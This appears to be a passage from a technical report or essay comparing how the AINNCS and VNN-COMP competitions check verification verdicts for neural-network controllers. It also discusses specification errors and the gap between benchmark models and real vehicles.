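If a tool reports that a controller fails, it can give a starting state from which the system breaks the specification, and anyone can check this by simulating the run from that state. A "verified" result is harder to check because it covers infinitely many runs. The repeatability evaluation confirms that the tool gives the same answer again, but nobody checks the proof.

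Readers therefore have to rely on agreement between tools. In 2026 the three sample-and-hold tools returned "verified" for 14 instances, and at least two tools proved each one. This is good evidence against programming errors, because the tools use separate software for the plant and different methods for the network.

Agreement between tools is weaker evidence that a result is correct when the tools share components. NNV used CORA to analyze its nonlinear plants (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025 report), so an error in CORA's plant analysis could have led both tools to the same wrong verdict. immrax and CROWN-Reach both use CROWN to bound the network. A flaw in that method would affect both tools, though a coding error would affect only one if the two teams wrote separate code.

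The VerticalCAS verdicts are also weak evidence about the tools' usual code. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports a problem with several networks and discrete time, so both teams wrote special programs for VerticalCAS. These programs produced eight of CORA's 20 verdicts and four of JuliaReach's 15.

A more basic limit is that a wrong "verified" result leads to a contradiction only if another tool finds a violation. CORA and CROWN-Reach look for violations by simulating sampled runs, which works well when a large part of the initial set leads to violations but badly when only a tiny part does. If two tools both missed such a part, the table would list the problem as verified by both.

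There are also too few instances to estimate how often a tool is wrong. If CORA gave a wrong answer on 14 percent of problems like these, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 20 right.

### What VNN-COMP found when it checked

VNN-COMP has thousands of instances and checks some of the answers. A tool gets 10 points for correctly proving a property or finding a violation, nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Answering therefore raises its expected score only if its chance of being wrong is below one in sixteen. GoTube's 90 percent confidence level allows up to a one in ten chance of error, which would be too high under these rules, although no other tool contradicted its answers.

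The organisers usually don't know whether a property holds. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply the input that causes it. The organisers run the network on that input, and if the output breaks the property, all the claimed proofs were wrong.

The 2025 competition checked claimed violations in two ways. The strict check accepted a violation only if the replayed output broke the property. The other check also accepted outputs that came within a millionth of breaking it. The table shows the results for the regular track. The wrong answers include violations claimed without a valid input.

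| Tool | Instances settled, strict check | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

CORA and NNV are long-standing AINNCS tools, and CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN. For every tool, the additional errors in the last column equal the number of claimed proofs that the tolerant check no longer accepted. But some of these proofs may have been correct, since a property can hold by a margin of less than a millionth. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

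The errors can't be used to estimate how often CORA is wrong in a closed loop, because its VNN-COMP entry uses ordinary zonotopes on a graphics card. They do show that a program can give a wrong answer even when its method is sound on paper. SobolBox, by contrast, relies on sampled runs, as GoTube does, and its developers say that its claims of safety are not proofs. About a third of the 1,122 properties it declared safe under the strict check became errors under the tolerant one. GoTube's clean record on 15 instances is therefore weak evidence that sampling can be trusted in general.

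In 2026 the organisers changed the rule again, and the input must now satisfy the specification exactly. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that claimed a proof. The check also caught invalid inputs from Agate, a new tool. A late bug had produced them, and this contributed to Agate's last place.

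### Which checks would work for closed loops

AINNCS could require every tool that reports "falsified" to give the starting state of a run that violates the specification, along with the pilot's choices in VerticalCAS. This would have exposed NNV's doubtful VerticalCAS verdicts in 2020 and 2021, because NNV could not have supplied a valid run for a violation that does not exist. It would also settle what immrax's "falsified" result on attitude control means.

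Replaying a violation would take more care than in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run the network once. In a closed loop, they would have to run it up to 500 times and solve a differential equation between runs, and every step adds a small numerical error. CORA and JuliaReach already account for these errors by enclosing a violating run in a computed set. The organisers could do the same for every reported violation, preferably with a tool other than the one that found it. Runs whose enclosure only partly crosses the limit could go in a separate category for borderline cases, as in VNN-COMP.

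VNN-COMP's penalty for wrong answers would be harder to adopt in AINNCS. The penalty makes sense only if tools are ranked, and AINNCS has too few instances for it. Under VNN-COMP's points, before any weighting, CROWN-Reach's 21 verdicts in 2026 would be worth 210 points, and a single error would reduce the total to 50. Marking a refuted verdict as wrong in the table would be enough.

Problems with known answers would test the "verified" verdicts directly. VNN-COMP has two such sets. SoundnessBench consists of networks with hidden violations that the usual search methods rarely find, so a tool that reports "verified" on one of them almost certainly has a bug. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into small networks. The property being checked fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

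For a closed loop, problems with known answers would be easiest to build from linear plants with linear controllers. The organisers could calculate the reachable set precisely and set a safety limit just inside or just outside the true range. This would test the plant analysis but hardly the treatment of the network. A problem like those in SoundnessBench would need a controller trained to fail in a small part of the initial set, which is the kind of failure that simulation is most likely to miss.

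The organisers could also simulate thousands of runs and check that every run stays inside the sets each tool computes. One run outside would prove that the sets are wrong, even if the verdict is right. POLAR's developers reported this fault when they ran CORA on the quadrotor. CORA's and JuliaReach's developers already plot simulated runs over most of their sets, but they inspect these plots themselves. In VNN-COMP 2026, the tool ACT makes a similar comparison automatically for networks alone.

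Kaulen and colleagues name a more ambitious long-term goal of requiring tools to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Researchers have begun to do this for networks on their own. In a closed loop, the proof would have to cover every pass through the network and every control period of the plant. The checker would need guaranteed bounds on the solutions of the differential equations, so it would itself be a small reachability tool.

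Such checks are becoming more useful as people start to write these tools with AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the AI programming tool Claude Code to build vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Replaying an input shows whether a violation is real, regardless of who wrote the program, but a claimed proof still depends on the program being correct.

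Tobias Ladner and Taylor Johnson help run both competitions, so the AINNCS organisers know these rules well. The main obstacle is probably building a common checker, which requires machine-readable problems.

### Problems written in plain text

Each AINNCS team has to translate the specifications from ordinary text into a form its own tool accepts. The 2026 report contains several passages that even a careful newcomer could misread or copy incorrectly.

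| Problem | Printed description | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | climb "at least 1500 ft/s" | the unit must be feet per minute |
| VerticalCAS | the time until the aircraft meet grows by 1 at each step | the text says that it falls by 1 |
| Cart-pole | moment of inertia ¾ml², with the value 0.0105 | the formula gives 0.0101 |
| TORA | two controllers with sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output | the results call one "sigmoid" and the other "ReLU/tanh" |
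| Quadrotor | bring the "attitude" x₃ to a goal region | x₃ is the altitude |
| Attitude control | show that the specification "does not hold" | the teams prove that the system avoids the unsafe region |

Some of these slips are harmless, because the context makes the meaning clear. The error in the climb rate, however, could affect a calculation. When the network repeats an advisory, the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies with it. If the required climb rate is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, an aircraft that starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second complies after about five seconds at the middle acceleration. With the printed unit, it would still be far from complying after ten seconds and would keep accelerating. The verdict would probably stay the same, because the aircraft is above the intruder and a faster climb only takes it further away, so two teams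 could compute different sets without noticing.

The sign error is more serious because the time until the aircraft meet is one of the network's three inputs. A team that copied the printed formula would give the network the wrong time from the second step on and might get different advisories. CORA's plots show the time counting down, so at least the CORA team used the intended formula.

Problem descriptions can also be ambiguous. The unicycle's disturbance is described as "a bounded error", which could mean an unknown constant or a value that changes over time. JuliaReach's developers still assume a constant. Their proof therefore covers fewer cases than a proof for a changing disturbance would, but it gets the same tick in the table.

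Sasaki and colleagues defend the plain formats as convenient because any team can extract the equations from a MATLAB function. They also write that a standard format would make it easier for new tools to join, and suggest a single file for the control period, the specification and the connection between controller and plant.

VNN-COMP's experience shows that this takes time. It has used a common specification format, VNN-LIB, since 2021, but the first version had no precise grammar. Every team wrote its own reader, and the readers differed in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made readers in several programming languages. It also allows nonlinear operations and more than one network. These additions might be enough to describe a closed loop in discrete time, where each step is a formula. The 2026 description doesn't mention differential equations,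 so most AINNCS problems would probably need an extension.

One kind of closed-loop problem already fits into VNN-COMP. A benchmark set called cersyve combines the controller, the plant and a safety certificate into one network for a single time step. The certificate is a function that marks some states as safe. The tools have to prove that every marked state meets the safety constraints and that the next state is also marked. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever, so the tools don't have to follow it through hundreds of steps. The nine control tasks have two to six state variables. But somebody has to find the certificate first, as with the control envelopes of Teuber and colleagues.

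A standard file would make the tools' answers comparable, but people would still have to check that it describes the right aircraft. If the organisers wrote 1,500 feet per second into it, every tool would use the same wrong number and all the verdicts would agree.

### From the model to a vehicle

The docking controller has about 67,000 weights. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 has 138 million and takes images of 150,000 numbers as input. AINNCS tools can't yet handle networks of that scale in a control loop, so their results don't cover a car that steers by camera.

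VNN-COMP's LinearizeNN problem shows one way to include a camera. Its controller uses camera images to keep an aircraft on a taxiway. To avoid reasoning about every possible image, researchers added a second network that generates the controller's input image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs. But a proof then applies only to generated images, and someone has to show that real images are similar enough to them.

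AINNCS controllers read the true state, without sensor errors. This assumption can matter in the docking problem, where the spacecraft may start as little as 0.007 metres per second below its speed limit. If it could measure its speed only to within 0.01 metres per second, it could not tell whether it was obeying the limit at that starting point.

The specifications also cover only a fixed time, from 0.4 seconds for one double pendulum to 40 seconds for docking, and a proof doesn't apply after that. Sometimes a reader can extend a proof. CORA's partial proof for the cart-pole starts with the cart within 0.04 of the centre, the pole within 0.04 radians of upright and both velocities within 0.02 of zero. From eight to ten seconds, the position, angle and angular velocity all stay within 0.001 of zero. The specification doesn't restrict the cart's velocity, but the cart can't move fast while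 it stays in a band 0.002 wide and the pole hardly moves. With the printed equations, its velocity at ten seconds is at most about 0.013. All four values are then inside the starting ranges, so the proof applies again from that point.

The system is therefore back inside its starting set, so the same proof applies to each following ten seconds. If CORA's result is right, the controller keeps bringing the cart and pole back to the centre indefinitely. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues hoped for such extensions in 2019, but the 2026 report doesn't mention this one. The argument doesn't work for cruise control, where the distance between the cars keeps shrinking.

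A "verified" result is correct for the model, but the models are often far from any real machine. Both pendulums use a gravity of 1. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about a tenth of the Earth's gravity and less than the Moon's. On Earth, gravity would accelerate the single pendulum downward at about 18 radians per second squared from its lowest starting position, compared with 1.85 in the model. The controller would need a torque of about −2.5 at the start to meet the specification and gives only about −0.5, so the rod would almost certainly fall. The airplane's controller sets three forces and three turning moments directly, and the model leaves out the wings and rudder that would have to produce them.

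A proof is also only as informative as its specification. All the tools verify the controller in the cruise-control problem, but the requirement is so weak that many bad controllers would pass. The following car could accelerate at 0.8 metres per second squared for the full five seconds while the car in front brakes, and still keep the required distance.

The cruise-control result applies to a real car only under narrow conditions. The car must respond to commands exactly as the equations describe and measure speeds and distances without error ten times a second. If it then starts 79 to 100 metres behind another car, at nearly the speeds in the benchmark, and the car ahead brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, it will keep the required distance for five seconds. The proof shows that the network won't make a bad decision in this situation, but it doesn't cover worn brakes, a wet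 road, a faulty sensor or a car that cuts in.

Engineers can narrow the gap by measuring how far the real vehicle departs from the equations and adding the difference to the model as a disturbance. Of the twelve plants, only the unicycle has such a term, and it allows an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration. Over ten seconds, an uncorrected error of that size changes the speed by at most 0.001. An error of 0.1, which is more plausible for a real car, could change the speed by 1, while the goal allows only 0.3 in either direction. The controller would have to correct most of that error, and the tool would have to prove that it does.
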